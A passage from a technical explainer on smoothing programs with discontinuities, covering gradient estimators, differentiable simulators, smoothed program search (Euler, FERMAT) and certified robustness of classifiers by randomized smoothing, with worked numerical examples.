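The error in the last row is 25 times the slope, even though adding 100 to a program's output doesn't change its shape. In practice, the estimator therefore needs a baseline, a number to subtract from the output. Choromanski and colleagues describe two ways to cancel a constant. One subtracts the program's output on the input without noise. The other runs the program on both x + σZ and x − σZ and uses half the difference. With four runs each, the first has the lower error on a linear function, but the second is better at the bottom of the bowl |x|², where it gives exactly the right slope, zero. Choromanski and colleagues also prove that choosing noise directions at right angles to each other lowers the expected squared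 error. For N mirrored pairs, with N no larger than the number of inputs, the reduction is (N − 1)/N times the squared length of the gradient.

Even with these remedies, a search based on sampling can still get stuck on a plateau. At 3σ below the threshold, the smoothed branch has a slope of 0.0044/σ, but only about one run in 740 crosses the jump. In 87 per cent of batches of 100 runs, every run returns 0, so the estimated slope is 0.

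The number of inputs also matters when estimating the gradient, because we have to estimate every input's effect from the single number each run returns. Suh and colleagues bound the variance of the estimated gradient by a quantity proportional to the number of noisy inputs, the square of the largest output and 1/σ², so narrower noise makes the gradient harder to estimate.

Two recent papers build on the noise-weighted formula. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses it in reinforcement learning. *Convergence of a class of gradient-free optimisation schemes* (2025) analyses descent on functions that may have jumps, with both the step size and the noise shrinking over time. Gaussian noise has an advantage over uniform noise here because averaging once is enough to give a function with a derivative everywhere. Averaging a jump over uniform noise gives a straight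 ramp with a corner at each end, so Gupal and Norkin, who used uniform noise in 1977, had to average twice. The 2025 paper shows that Gaussian noise also makes the gradient depend more favourably on the noise scale, which relaxes the conditions on the step size.

### Simulated collisions and friction

Physics simulators are programs with many jumps. A thrown ball either clears a wall or hits it, and a paddle either meets the ball or misses. Some simulators supply derivatives, and Suh and colleagues asked whether these help to tune a controller. One might expect the bias to disappear if the simulator replaces each jump with a steep but continuous ramp. Many simulators do this for friction, which reverses abruptly when two surfaces change sliding direction.

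In theory it does disappear. Suppose the ramp rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.001σ. Its derivative is 1,000/σ on the ramp and 0 elsewhere, and a noisy input centred on the ramp lands on it with a probability of about 0.0004. The average derivative is therefore 0.40/σ, the correct value. But in 96 per cent of batches of 100 runs, every run misses the ramp, so the estimate and its apparent error are both 0. This is the same problem as the rare branch with a huge output, except that it now affects the derivative. Suh and colleagues call it "empirical bias". As the ramp narrows, the true variance grows in proportion to 1/width, while the variance in a typical sample falls to zero.

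Derivatives can also be noisy without rare events. Stiff springs, which simulators use to keep solid bodies apart, produce steep slopes throughout contact. In a chaotic system such as a double pendulum, the derivatives of successive time steps multiply, and their product can become enormous over a long simulation even if the smoothed objective changes gently. The noise-weighted estimator avoids both problems because it never differentiates the simulator.

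Their experiments agree with this analysis. In one task, a controller pushes one block into another over 200 time steps. Averaged derivatives gave faster progress with a soft spring (stiffness 10), and noise-weighted outputs did better with a stiff one (1,000). In two other tasks, bias also affected where the search ended. In the first, which transfers momentum from a ball to a pivoting bar, the best result lies close to the point where the ball misses the bar and performance drops. The smoothed objective has its optimum at a safe distance from this point. The search reached that optimum with the noise-weighted estimator, but went past the drop with averaged derivatives. In the second, a tennis-like game with 21 controller parameters, averaged derivatives led to a controller that still missed many balls, while the noise-weighted estimator produced one that returned them from a range of starting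 positions.

Suh and colleagues then combined the two estimates, with weight α on the derivatives and 1 − α on the noise-weighted outputs. The usual way of choosing α gives more weight to the estimate with the smaller sample variance, so if every sampled derivative were zero, it would put all the weight on the derivatives. They therefore limit α when the two estimates differ by more than a chosen tolerance. The combination worked on their tasks, and on the tennis and friction tasks it converged slightly faster than noise-weighted outputs alone.

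That tolerance was hard to set. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated the experiments and needed values from 0.005 to 100 million, depending on the task. They propose a simpler check. If the outputs in a batch vary more than the derivatives can explain, a hidden jump is likely, and the search should use only the noise-weighted estimate. On the one-branch program, for example, the outputs near the threshold are a mix of zeros and ones, while the derivatives are all zero. A single setting of this check worked on all the tasks they took from the earlier study, and the check stayed reliable with small batches.

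Onoda and colleagues also tested three robot simulations: a cart balancing a pole, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". To provoke empirical bias, they made the contacts 10 times as hard as usual for the ant and 50 times as hard for the hopper. Weighting by sample variance, with separate weights for each time step and each control signal and no check for jumps, gave the best results on the ant and the hopper. They conclude that variance, not empirical bias, is the main obstacle on these benchmarks. The evidence is indirect, because they did not try their own check on the robots but inferred that it was unnecessary when the 2022 method did no better there than plain variance weighting. Their repeat of the original experiments did confirm that bias is a problem where collisions or friction produce sharp jumps.

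### Sampling compared with the symbolic interpreter

Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger tested the 2010 objection more directly. Their tool, DiscoGrad, translates C++ programs so that either the symbolic interpreter or a sampling method can estimate their smoothed gradients. It includes a new estimator that uses the program's derivatives and adds the effect of jumps, which those derivatives leave out.

Changing the input changes both the output of each route through the program and the probability of taking it, and both effects contribute to the slope of the smoothed output. Averaging derivatives captures only the first. To estimate the second, DiscoGrad records how far each noisy run was from the threshold of every test it reached. It uses these distances to estimate the density of runs at the threshold, then multiplies this density by the derivative of the tested quantity and by an estimate of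 the output near the branch. For the one-branch program, the density at the threshold is φ((x − a)/σ)/σ, the derivative is 1 and the outputs on the two sides differ by 1. The product is the exact slope, whereas the average of the derivatives is 0.

The derivative of the tested quantity also shows which inputs affect each test, so the estimator doesn't have to infer this from the final output. But it needs enough runs to reach every test, and few runs reach the inner tests when branches are deeply nested. Its approximations, such as counting runs far from the threshold, can also introduce bias.

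Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger compared this estimator with the interpreter, noise-weighted outputs and two gradient-free search methods (a genetic algorithm and simulated annealing). They judged every solution by running the original program. The task in the traffic problem is to time the lights on a square grid of junctions. The other tasks are to set a hotel's booking limits, train a small neural network to run an air conditioner, and fit a simulation of 200 people to the course of an epidemic.

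| Problem | Parameters | Most successful methods | Symbolic interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel | 56 | Several, with revenue of about 53,200 | Level with the best |
| Air conditioner | 82 | Interpreter; noise-weighted with baseline | Among the best two |
| Epidemic | 102 | Genetic algorithm; noise-weighted with baseline | Too slow to compete |
| Traffic, 10 × 10 | 100 | New estimator | Under 300 steps in the time allowed |
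| Traffic, 20 × 20 | 400 | New estimator | No substantial progress |
| Traffic, 40 × 40 | 1,600 | New estimator | Not run |

The interpreter did well when there was little branching or the branches had limited effects. On a 2 × 2 traffic grid with four parameters, its gradients were the most accurate of all, and tracking eight routes was enough for good results. On larger problems its gradients were often far too small, and tracking more routes didn't reliably improve them. For the hotel, it worked best with only four routes and the rule that discards the lightest ones. The rules that merge routes needed up to a hundred times as much computation.

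The noise-weighted estimator with a baseline made good progress on every problem. Without the baseline, it needed orders of magnitude more runs for the same accuracy. A likely reason is the large constant in the outputs, since a hotel revenue of around 53,000 has the same effect as the 100 in the last row of the earlier table. On the largest traffic grid, the new estimator did far better than the noise-weighted one, which had to estimate the effects of 1,600 lights from a single measure of traffic flow.

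In these results, 100 runs per step were often enough, which counts against the claim that sampling is hopeless. A search can tolerate noisy slope estimates because later steps correct earlier ones. But these problems are also easier for sampling than the rare-branch example. For instance, a hotel with 100 rooms can earn only so much in a week, so no rare route can dominate the average. Kreikemeyer and Andelfinger also reported each method at its best settings, after trying three noise scales and three learning rates per problem and varying the number of runs or routes. Someone with a new program would have to do this tuning too.

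### Smoothing the tests instead of the input

We can also make the program itself continuous, so that averaging its derivatives becomes correct. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (Khajwal, Ong and Wagner, 2023) does this for programs that draw their own random numbers. It replaces each branch test with the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−t/η)), where t is the tested quantity and η sets the width of the transition. The program then returns a blend of its two branches.

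Their example shows what can go wrong without the sigmoid. A program draws a standard Gaussian number s and returns −θ²/2, plus 1 if s + θ is at least 0. We want the θ with the highest average output. The average of the individual runs' derivatives is −θ, so a search that follows it stops at θ = 0, where the average output is 0.50. The true slope of the average output is −θ + φ(θ), which reaches zero at about θ = 0.37, where the average output is 0.58. With the sigmoid, each run's derivative includes a contribution from the branch, and the average of these derivatives is the correct slope of the blended program.

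Khajwal and colleagues prove that, for programs that pass certain automatic checks, a small enough η brings the blended problem as close to the original as required. In their experiments, the method converged about as well as an earlier unbiased correction and took less time. Its variance, adjusted for the amount of computation, was lower by orders of magnitude. But η can't be arbitrarily small in practice, because a narrow sigmoid is another steep ramp. The variance of its derivative grows in proportion to 1/η, and a small sample may miss the transition.

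Softening a test is not the same as averaging over noise on the input. For a single test the two curves look alike, but three differences matter in longer programs:

- The tests x > 0 and 1000x > 0 are equivalent, and noise on x smooths them equally. A sigmoid with the same η makes the second transition a thousand times narrower.
- Repeated tests cause the same error as in the symbolic interpreter. If a program returns 1 only when x > 0 succeeds twice, multiplying two sigmoids gives 0.25 at x = 0 instead of 0.5.
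- The maximum slope of 0.40/σ for outputs between 0 and 1 no longer applies. The slope now depends on η and on how quickly the tested quantity changes, so we can't bound it without examining the program.

*GradInf*, from July 2026, aims to treat gradient estimation more generally. It handles programs with finite loops and both discrete and continuous random draws, and can express several of the main types of estimator. It does not yet handle unbounded recursion, which occurs in simulations of particle showers, because it is hard to couple runs when loops vary in length. Coupling runs means linking their random draws so that comparisons between them are less noisy. *GradInf* also does not support baselines learned during optimization, which are common in reinforcement learning.

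### Training a neural network to imitate the branches

A neural network can also stand in for the program. *NEUZZ* (2018) introduced this idea to fuzzing, which runs software on large numbers of generated inputs to find security flaws. NEUZZ trains a network to predict which jumps between blocks of code an input will cause. The network is differentiable, so its gradient indicates which parts of the input to change to reach a different part of the program. NEUZZ uses this gradient to generate new test inputs and continues to train the network as it runs. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller, 2023) re-evaluated this approach.

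This is "program smoothing" in a looser sense, because there is no noise scale and the network's output isn't an average of the program's outputs around the input. Its slopes describe the program only as well as the network has learned it. If no training input reaches a rare branch, the network has no example of it to learn from, so the 2010 worry about coverage applies here too. In fuzzing, though, a misleading slope does fairly little harm. The fuzzer runs the original program on every input it generates, so a bad suggestion wastes a run but can't produce a false crash.

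## Searching on the smoothed program and returning to the original

When an engineer tunes a thermostat, smoothing is only a temporary aid. The engineer will install the original program, jumps included, and needs settings that work well there. Wide noise makes the search easier but moves the minimum away from its place in the original program. Narrow noise leaves the minimum nearly in place but brings back the plateaus. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama's 2010 procedure therefore uses several noise scales in turn:

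1. Pick a random starting point and a large σ.
2. Run a local search on the smoothed program until it settles in a minimum.
3. Reduce σ and search again from the minimum just found. Repeat until σ is below a small threshold.
4. Run the original program at the final point, and keep the point if its output is the lowest so far.
5. Return to step 1 until time runs out.

The local search is the Nelder–Mead method of 1965, which needs no derivatives. It keeps n + 1 points for a program with n parameters, so with two parameters the points are the corners of a triangle. It compares the outputs at these points and replaces the worst point, usually with one on the opposite side of the others. The triangle moves downhill and shrinks around a minimum, and the search stops when the best output barely changes from one step to the next. Nelder–Mead can run on a function with jumps because it only compares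 outputs, but on a plateau all the outputs are the same, so it stops almost at once.

Step 4 runs the original program at the final point to get its true score, so the symbolic interpreter's false minima can waste a search but can't produce a false score. This check doesn't show whether a better point exists elsewhere. The published listing also doesn't specify how fast to reduce σ, only that each value be smaller than the last.

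### A cost with a cliff

Suppose a program returns 10 if x is below 1, and x otherwise. Its lowest value is 1, at x = 1, where the output jumps.

The smoothed cost is

F(x) = 10Φ((1 − x)/σ) + xΦ((x − 1)/σ) + σφ((x − 1)/σ).

Write u = (x − 1)/σ for the distance from the cliff in units of σ. The derivative of F is zero where

φ(u)/Φ(u) = σ/9,

and the 9 is the height of the cliff. The left side falls steadily towards zero as u grows, so the equation has exactly one solution, and F has a single minimum for every σ. As long as σ is less than about 7, this minimum lies to the right of the cliff.

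| σ | Minimum of F | Chance that noise at this point carries x below 1 | F at its minimum | F at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.65 | 19% | 5.66 | 6.70 |
| 1 | 2.63 | 5.1% | 3.12 | 5.90 |
| 0.1 | 1.27 | 0.37% | 1.30 | 5.54 |
| 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.03% | 1.04 | 5.50 |

A search from x = −3 shows why the order of the noise scales matters. With σ = 0.1, the cliff is 40 standard deviations away and F is flat as far as a computer can tell. With σ = 3, the slope at the same point is −0.40, so the search moves right and settles at 3.65. Restarting from there with σ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01 takes it to 2.63, 1.27 and 1.03. The original program returns 1.03 at the last point, about 3 per cent more than its minimum, and another round with σ = 0.001 would reach 1.004. (The 2010 interpreter leaves out the last term of F, so it would put the minimum for σ = 1 at 2.52.)

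Whether the displacement is an error depends on how someone will use x. If x is a constant in the code, the program will use exactly the value we give it, so 1.27 is worse than 1 and we should keep reducing σ.

If x is the setting of a dial that drifts with a standard deviation of 0.1, the third row of the table gives the real average costs. Setting the dial to 1 gives an average cost of 5.54, because the dial drifts over the cliff half the time. Setting it to 1.27 gives an average of 1.30. The displacement is now a safety margin of the right size, so we should stop at σ = 0.1. Continuing to 0.01 would give a setting of 1.03, which has an average cost of 4.35 under this drift. Step 4 would make the same mistake, since 1.03 has a lower cost than 1.27 in a single run without noise. The margin was useful in Suh and colleagues' experiments with the ball and the pivoting bar.

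Reducing σ gradually doesn't guarantee the best minimum either. Suppose the cost is 5 for x between 0 and 10, 0 for x between 20 and 20.1, and 10 everywhere else. With σ = 3, the wide interval lowers the smoothed cost by up to 4.5, and the narrow one by only 0.13. Unless the search starts close to 20, it goes to the wide interval and stays there as σ shrinks, with a final cost of 5. The procedure's only protection against this is trying many starting points.

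In their 2011 paper, Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama compare gradually reducing σ to a standard strategy in program verification, which starts with a coarse model of a program and refines it step by step. The comparison is imperfect because a sound coarse model includes all of the program's behaviour, whereas a heavily smoothed program can hide the best settings almost completely.

### The gearbox, the wheel and the thermostat

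The main experiment in Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama's 2010 paper tunes an automatic gearbox. The program simulates a five-gear car for 20 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds. The gears are most efficient at speeds of 5, 15, 25, 40 and 60. The four parameters, s₁ to s₄, are the speeds at which the controller leaves the first four gears. Each shift takes 0.8 seconds, during which the engine doesn't drive the car. The goal is to minimize the distance between the car's speed and a target speed over the whole run, so the controller should reach the target as soon as possible. The best settings are 14, 24, 40 and 65.

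This problem has plateaus because the shift speeds appear only in tests such as v ≥ s₂, where v is the current speed. If the car enters second gear at a speed of about 14, any lower value of s₂ makes the controller leave second gear immediately, so all those values have the same cost. If s₂ is above the highest speed the car reaches, the car never leaves second gear, so those values also share one cost. Between these extremes the cost changes in small steps, because the controller checks the speed only ten times a second. On the published plots this middle region looks smooth, with large plateaus and jumps towards the edges.

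Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama started all four parameters at the same value and ran Nelder–Mead with almost no smoothing, with σ = 1.5 and with σ = 5. When the parameters started at 50 or 40, the nearly unsmoothed search stayed on a plateau, where every setting it tried had the same objective value. The smoothed searches quickly found good settings, though not always the best ones. When the parameters started at 30, the nearly unsmoothed search did better than the smoothed ones, because it started in the middle region, where smoothing wasn't needed and only displaced the minimum.

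The paper recommends gradually reducing σ to correct this displacement, but each of these searches kept σ fixed. The gearbox results show that smoothing can get a search off a plateau, but they don't test the shrinking procedure. For the runs with almost no smoothing, the paper gives σ as 0.0001 in the text and 0.005 on the plots, though both values are negligible next to shift speeds of 14 to 65.

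The interpreter could keep only 80 mixture components, so it had to merge routes constantly when running the gearbox program. Merging a shift into second gear with a shift into third would set the variable for the next gear to a value between 2 and 3. Blurring the variable that counts down the time left in a shift would cause similar trouble. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama found that they had to keep both variables exact from step to step, or the minima of the smoothed program could become meaningless.

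Their second controller should turn a wheel from an angle of 2 radians to π radians by a set time. It is a PID controller, which computes a turning force from the remaining distance, the sum of that distance over time, and the current speed. Three parameters weight these quantities, and eight more determine when to apply a brake. The cost is 0 if the final angle is within 0.00001 radians of π, and 10 otherwise. Almost every setting therefore has a cost of 10, so a local search on the original program usually finds no difference between neighboring settings.

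After 90 iterations, the search without smoothing had a controller that kept the brake on the whole time while the wheel drifted near its starting angle. With σ = 0.01, the search found a controller that turned the wheel steadily and braked after about six time units, which stopped the wheel at π on time. The value of σ for the unsmoothed run is again uncertain, because the plot gives 0.001 and its caption gives 0.0001. The discrepancy matters more here than for the gearbox, because 0.001 is a tenth of the value that worked.

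It isn't obvious how smoothing helped so much here. The exact smoothed cost can drop well below 10 only if a substantial fraction of the noisy controllers hit a target 0.00002 radians wide. If the noise gave the final angle a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, the smoothed cost would never fall below 9.999. The published plots show much deeper valleys. Either many noisy controllers still stopped almost exactly at π, or the valleys came partly from the interpreter's approximations. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama don't discuss which.

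They do show one effect of those approximations. With σ = 0.2 and only 30 components, the smoothed cost has large jumps in the region where the wheel becomes unstable. With 150 components the jumps almost disappear, but the interpreter has to do more computation.

The thermostat is the simplest of the three. Its two parameters are the temperatures at which the heater switches on and off, and the error measures how far the room's temperature strays from a desired course. At the largest noise scale, about 7 degrees, two mixture components were enough to turn a patchy error surface into an even slope. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama report that Nelder-Mead failed on the original program and converged rapidly on the smoothed one, but they don't say how many searches they ran.

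Three small controllers, all chosen by the method's inventors, are weak evidence that smoothing helps with programs in general. The paper shows individual searches but doesn't estimate how often either method succeeds from a random start.

### A hundred attempts at parking

The tool paper *Euler* (2012) does give such an estimate, for a program that parks a car. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama wrote a controller that reverses in a straight line until time t₁, turns the wheels towards the curb until time t₂, and then turns them away. The search adjusts four parameters, the two times and the two rates of turning, to minimize the distance between the car's final position and the intended one. They used the full procedure, reducing σ in stages.

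They ran it from 100 random starting points, with each parameter between −10 and 10. The lowest cost either method found was 10.6003, and 68 of the 100 smoothed searches reached it. Without smoothing, only 26 searches ended with a cost between 10 and 15, and the most common result was a cost of about 40, with the car badly parked.

The paper compares success rates per starting point and reports no running times. If an unsmoothed search succeeds 26 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.74⁴, or 70 per cent, which is about as good as one smoothed search. A smoothed search could easily take more than four times as long as an unsmoothed one, because it runs Nelder–Mead once for each noise scale and every evaluation has to follow many routes through the program. *NEUZZ*, which proposes a rival method, describes smoothing based on a program's source code as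 too slow for real-world programs.

The solution printed in *Euler* also shows that a search optimizes the program as written. Its times, t₁ = −37.1 and t₂ = −41.2, both fall before the simulation starts at time 0. The car therefore never reverses in a straight line, and it turns its wheels towards the curb for only one time step before turning them away. Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama call the result an excellent parking job, and the car does end up where it should, but not by the manoeuvre that the programmer described. Any other pair of negative times would give the same result, so the minimum lies on a plateau. Euler lets a programmer suggest a range for each parameter, but uses it only to choose the starting point.

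### Searching for a proof as well

Running the original program at the end shows how the chosen settings perform on the inputs tried, but proves nothing about other inputs. An aircraft controller may need a proof that covers those too. *Bridging Boolean and Quantitative Synthesis Using Smoothed Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, Clochard and Solar-Lezama, 2014) describes a tool, FERMAT, that searches for settings that have a low average cost and provably satisfy a safety condition.

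A small example from the paper shows how the two goals can conflict. A program sets y to x + 1 if x > c and to 10 otherwise, where x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. We want a c that makes y low on average but always within 10 of c. For c between 0 and 10, the average of y is 6.05 + c − (c + 1)²/20. At c = 0 the average is only 6.00, but y is above 10 for one input in ten, which breaks the condition. The best safe choice is c = 1, which a search on the average alone would miss because the average there is higher, at 6.85.

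To prove such a condition, FERMAT uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on whole sets of inputs at once. It divides the input distribution into pieces, like the bars of a histogram. For each piece it records the region covered and the total probability, but not how the probability is spread within the region. If a test in the program splits a piece, FERMAT has to allow for all of the piece's probability going to either branch. It multiplies each piece's probability by the highest output the piece can reach, then adds the results to get an upper bound on the average output.

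These bounds are sound, meaning that the true average can't exceed them, but they jump. Suppose x lies in [0, 1] with probability 0.4 and in [2, 3] with probability 0.6, and the program adds 5 to x if x > 0.99 and subtracts 5 otherwise. The second piece reaches at most 8. The first piece reaches at most 6, and all of its probability could lie above 0.99, so the upper bound is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2. If we shorten the first piece to [0, 0.99], it reaches at most −4.01, and the bound falls to about 3.2. A local search on such a bound therefore has the same trouble as a local search on a program with branches.

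Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore smooth the abstract interpretation itself. They make two changes, both controlled by a parameter β, which in this paper isn't simply the standard deviation of added noise:

- Each fragment of a piece gets a weight α between 0 and 1, which falls continuously to 0 as the fragment shrinks. In the example, the sliver gets α = 0.01.
- A weighted average replaces the highest output. It takes the two ends of each fragment's output range and gives an end with value b the weight αe^(b/β). When β is large, this is close to an ordinary average. As β approaches 0, the highest value dominates.

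The paper prints these results for the example:

| Bound on the average output | First piece [0, 1] | First piece [0, 0.99] |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, no smoothing | 7.2 | 3.16 |
| Smoothed, β = 10 | 2.87 | 2.76 |
| Smoothed, β = 1 | 7.02 | 2.92 |

(The 3.16 comes from using −4.1 in place of −4.01, and should be 3.20. For β = 10, the paper's formula gives 2.84 and 2.72.)

With β = 10, the jump shrinks from about 4 to about 0.1, but 2.87 isn't a valid bound. If all the probability in the first piece sits at x = 1 and all that in the second at x = 3, the true average is 7.2. The smoothed analysis is therefore unsound for every positive β and can't prove anything. It becomes sound only in the limit as β goes to 0. By β = 1 the figures are already close to the sound ones, but most of the jump is back. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the smoothed bounds are continuous for every positive β, but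 continuity doesn't limit how steep they are.

FERMAT's search follows the same pattern as the 2010 method. FERMAT starts from random settings with a large β and uses Nelder–Mead to minimize the smoothed bound on the average cost, plus a penalty that rises when the smoothed bound on the probability of failure exceeds its limit. It then multiplies β by a constant factor below 1 and searches again from the last minimum. While β is positive, FERMAT also replaces the candidate settings with a small ball of settings around them, much as the 2010 method added noise to the parameters.

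When β is small enough, FERMAT checks the final settings with the sound analysis. If the check proves the safety condition, FERMAT returns the settings. Otherwise, it starts again from a new random point. An unsound search can't lead to a false proof, because the proof comes only from this final check. But the search may run indefinitely without finding settings that pass.

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested FERMAT on a thermostat and an aircraft controller, with 80 random starts for each. They compared it with two other methods that use Nelder–Mead. One minimized the sound bounds without smoothing. The other ran the program on a fixed sample of inputs and minimized the average cost and failure rate on that sample.

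The new thermostat has random inputs: an outside temperature clustered around 30, 35 and 50, and a target close to 75. The task is to choose the switching temperatures and the heater's output to minimise the distance from the target after 40 steps, under conditions that include keeping the room below 120 degrees with a probability of at least 0.9. The search on sampled inputs found the settings with the lowest average distance from the target in practice, but they were hard to prove safe. For 60 of the 80 starts, the proven upper bound on the probability of failure was above 2.5 per cent, and for 10 it was above 50 per cent. These controllers may fail less often than that, but the analysis couldn't prove it. Both searches that used the analysis usually ended with a bound close to zero.

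Smoothing made less difference. Compared with an unsmoothed search using the same analysis, it lowered both the average cost measured on sampled inputs (p = 0.027) and the proven bound on that cost (p < 0.01), though Chaudhuri and colleagues describe these differences as "not very big". The bound on the probability of failure did not differ significantly (p = 0.25). On the thermostat, the safety proofs therefore came mainly from including the analysis in the search, and smoothing slightly improved the cost of the settings it found.

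The aircraft controller steers a plane around another one and back to its course. The parameters to search over are the distance at which the manoeuvre starts and the time spent in each part of it. The search minimises the total delay subject to safety conditions, which include a minimum distance between the planes. The delay is linear in the parameters, so it has no jumps to smooth. All the discontinuity comes from the safety conditions, since a small change in the parameters can take the planes from a safe distance to an unsafe one.

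Chaudhuri and colleagues report that smoothing had a large effect on the delay here, but again no significant effect on the bound for the probability of failure. A plausible reason why smoothing the safety conditions mainly improved the delay is that the unsmoothed search found safe settings and then got stuck at the sudden penalty for leaving the safe region, whereas a gradual penalty let the search move along the region's edge to a shorter manoeuvre. The paper doesn't test this explanation. It also gives no running times for the three methods, so, as with the parked car, the advantage is shown only per starting point.

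## Certifying a classifier by voting over noisy inputs

With a classifier, unlike a thermostat, we use the smoothed version instead of the original. We do this to defend against attacks. If a neural network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker can usually make it give a different label by changing the photograph too slightly for people to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences that seemed to work, but stronger attacks later defeated most of them. Cohen and colleagues instead wanted to prove that no change to the input within a certain distance can alter the label.

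They use Euclidean (ℓ2) distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the input numbers. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to turn one black pixel white, or to change 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness steps each.

### The procedure

The smoothed classifier returns the most probable label under the noise. For a neural network, nobody can compute the label probabilities exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by voting:

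1. Run the original classifier on 100 noisy copies of the input. Take the most common label, A, as a guess.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability of A that holds with 99.9 per cent confidence.
4. If p is not above one half, abstain. Otherwise, report the label A and the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and A gets 90,000 of the 100,000 votes. Then p is 0.897 and the certified radius is 0.63. If step 2 used only 100 copies and A got 90 votes, p would be 0.775 and the radius 0.38. Step 3 usually uses the bound Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, which is the probability of a vote for A at which a count this high or higher would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring.

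The second batch has to be new. If the same votes were used to pick the label and to estimate its share, the estimate would tend to be too high, because the label may have won partly by luck. A wrong guess in step 1 does no harm, because only the most probable label can have a true share above one half, so step 4 will almost always abstain.

For each input, the procedure has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting too large a radius. The guarantee applies to the ideal smoothed classifier, with its exact probabilities. A system in use would estimate the label from a smaller vote and abstain when the top two labels are too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by moving the input almost to the edge of the certified ball, where A's share may fall to just over one half. The ideal classifier still returns A there, but the system will often abstain, which the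 certificate does not rule out.

### Why the worst case is a flat boundary

Let pA be the probability of the top label and pB that of the runner-up. The theorem behind the procedure states that the smoothed classifier's label can't change within the radius

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

To prove it, we move the input from x to x + δ, where δ has length r, and the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. A's region, the set of points where the original classifier outputs A, has probability pA under the old cloud. We want to know how small its probability can be under the new one.

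At a point z, the new density divided by the old one is

exp((2δ·(z − x) − r²)/(2σ²)).

This ratio depends only on how far z lies in the direction of the move, and it increases with that distance. A loses the most if its region is the half-space behind a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, where the ratio is lowest. Any other region of probability pA includes some points in front of this boundary and leaves out some behind it. Swapping these two sets, which have equal probability under the old cloud, lowers the region's probability under the new one. This argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which identifies the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

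Now only the direction of δ matters, and in that direction the noise is an ordinary Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ. For the half-space to have probability pA, its boundary must lie a distance σΦ⁻¹(pA) ahead of x. After the move, it is only σΦ⁻¹(pA) − r ahead of the new centre. A's probability is therefore still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ).

The runner-up's probability rises most if its region is a half-space on the side towards which the input moves. It can then reach Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ), and no other label can exceed this. A stays ahead as long as Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ, which is equivalent to r < R.

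For example, if pA = 0.9, pB = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, moving the input by 0.3 leaves A with a probability of at least 0.75. The input would have to move by at least 0.64 for that probability to fall to one half.

The proof uses no property of the original classifier except the two probabilities, so the classifier can have any number of jumps. The formula for the radius doesn't depend on the input's dimension. The same two probabilities can't guarantee a larger radius. If pA + pB is at most 1, the two half-spaces don't overlap, so we can construct a classifier that returns A in one, B in the other and other labels in between. This classifier has exactly the given probabilities, and its smoothed label changes once the input moves farther than R in the chosen direction.

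The radius σΦ⁻¹(p) in the voting procedure is a simplified form. It assumes that the runner-up gets all the votes that A doesn't, which makes pB equal to 1 − pA and the two terms of R equal in size. With two labels the simplified radius is the same as the full one, but with many labels it can be much smaller. For σ = 0.5, if A has 70 per cent of the votes and no other label has more than 10, the full formula gives a radius of 0.45 and the simplified one gives 0.26. If A has only 45 per cent and no other label has more than 10, the procedure abstains, although the theorem would give a radius of 0.29.

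### One branch again

A classifier with one flat boundary is the one-branch program from the start of this text. Suppose it returns A if x > 2 and B otherwise, and the input is x = 3. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy stays above the threshold with probability Φ(2), or 0.977, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1, exactly the distance to the threshold. With σ = 3, the probability drops to 0.63, but the radius is still 3 × 1/3 = 1. In general, for an input x above a threshold a, the vote share for A is Φ((x − a)/σ). Applying σΦ⁻¹ to that share gives a radius of x − a, whatever the value of σ.

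Cohen and colleagues prove the same for a two-label linear classifier with any number of inputs. Smoothing doesn't change its labels, and the certified radius is the true distance to the boundary for every σ. The smoothed "if" that Chaudhuri and Solar-Lezama plotted in 2010 is therefore the worst case the 2019 classifier theorem allows, because no classifier with the same vote share can have a nearer change of label.

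For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which the original classifier returns −1 between −t and t and 1 everywhere else. With σ = 1 and t = 0.613, 54 per cent of the noisy copies of x = 0 land outside the interval, so the smoothed classifier returns 1 there with a certified radius of 0.1. Moving the input in either direction increases that share, so the smoothed classifier returns 1 everywhere and its true radius is infinite. The procedure certifies only 0.1 because it uses only the vote share, and a classifier with a single threshold 0.1 away would produce the same share.

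### The same radius from a Lipschitz constant

We can also derive the radius from the sharper limit given earlier on how fast a smoothed function can change. Under that limit, applying Φ⁻¹ to each label's probability gives a score with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. Over a distance r, A's score can therefore fall by at most r/σ, and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount. The lead starts at Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) and shrinks by at most 2r/σ, so it can't disappear before r reaches R. Brau and colleagues derive the radius this way in their October 2026 review to show that smoothing belongs to the same family as networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant.

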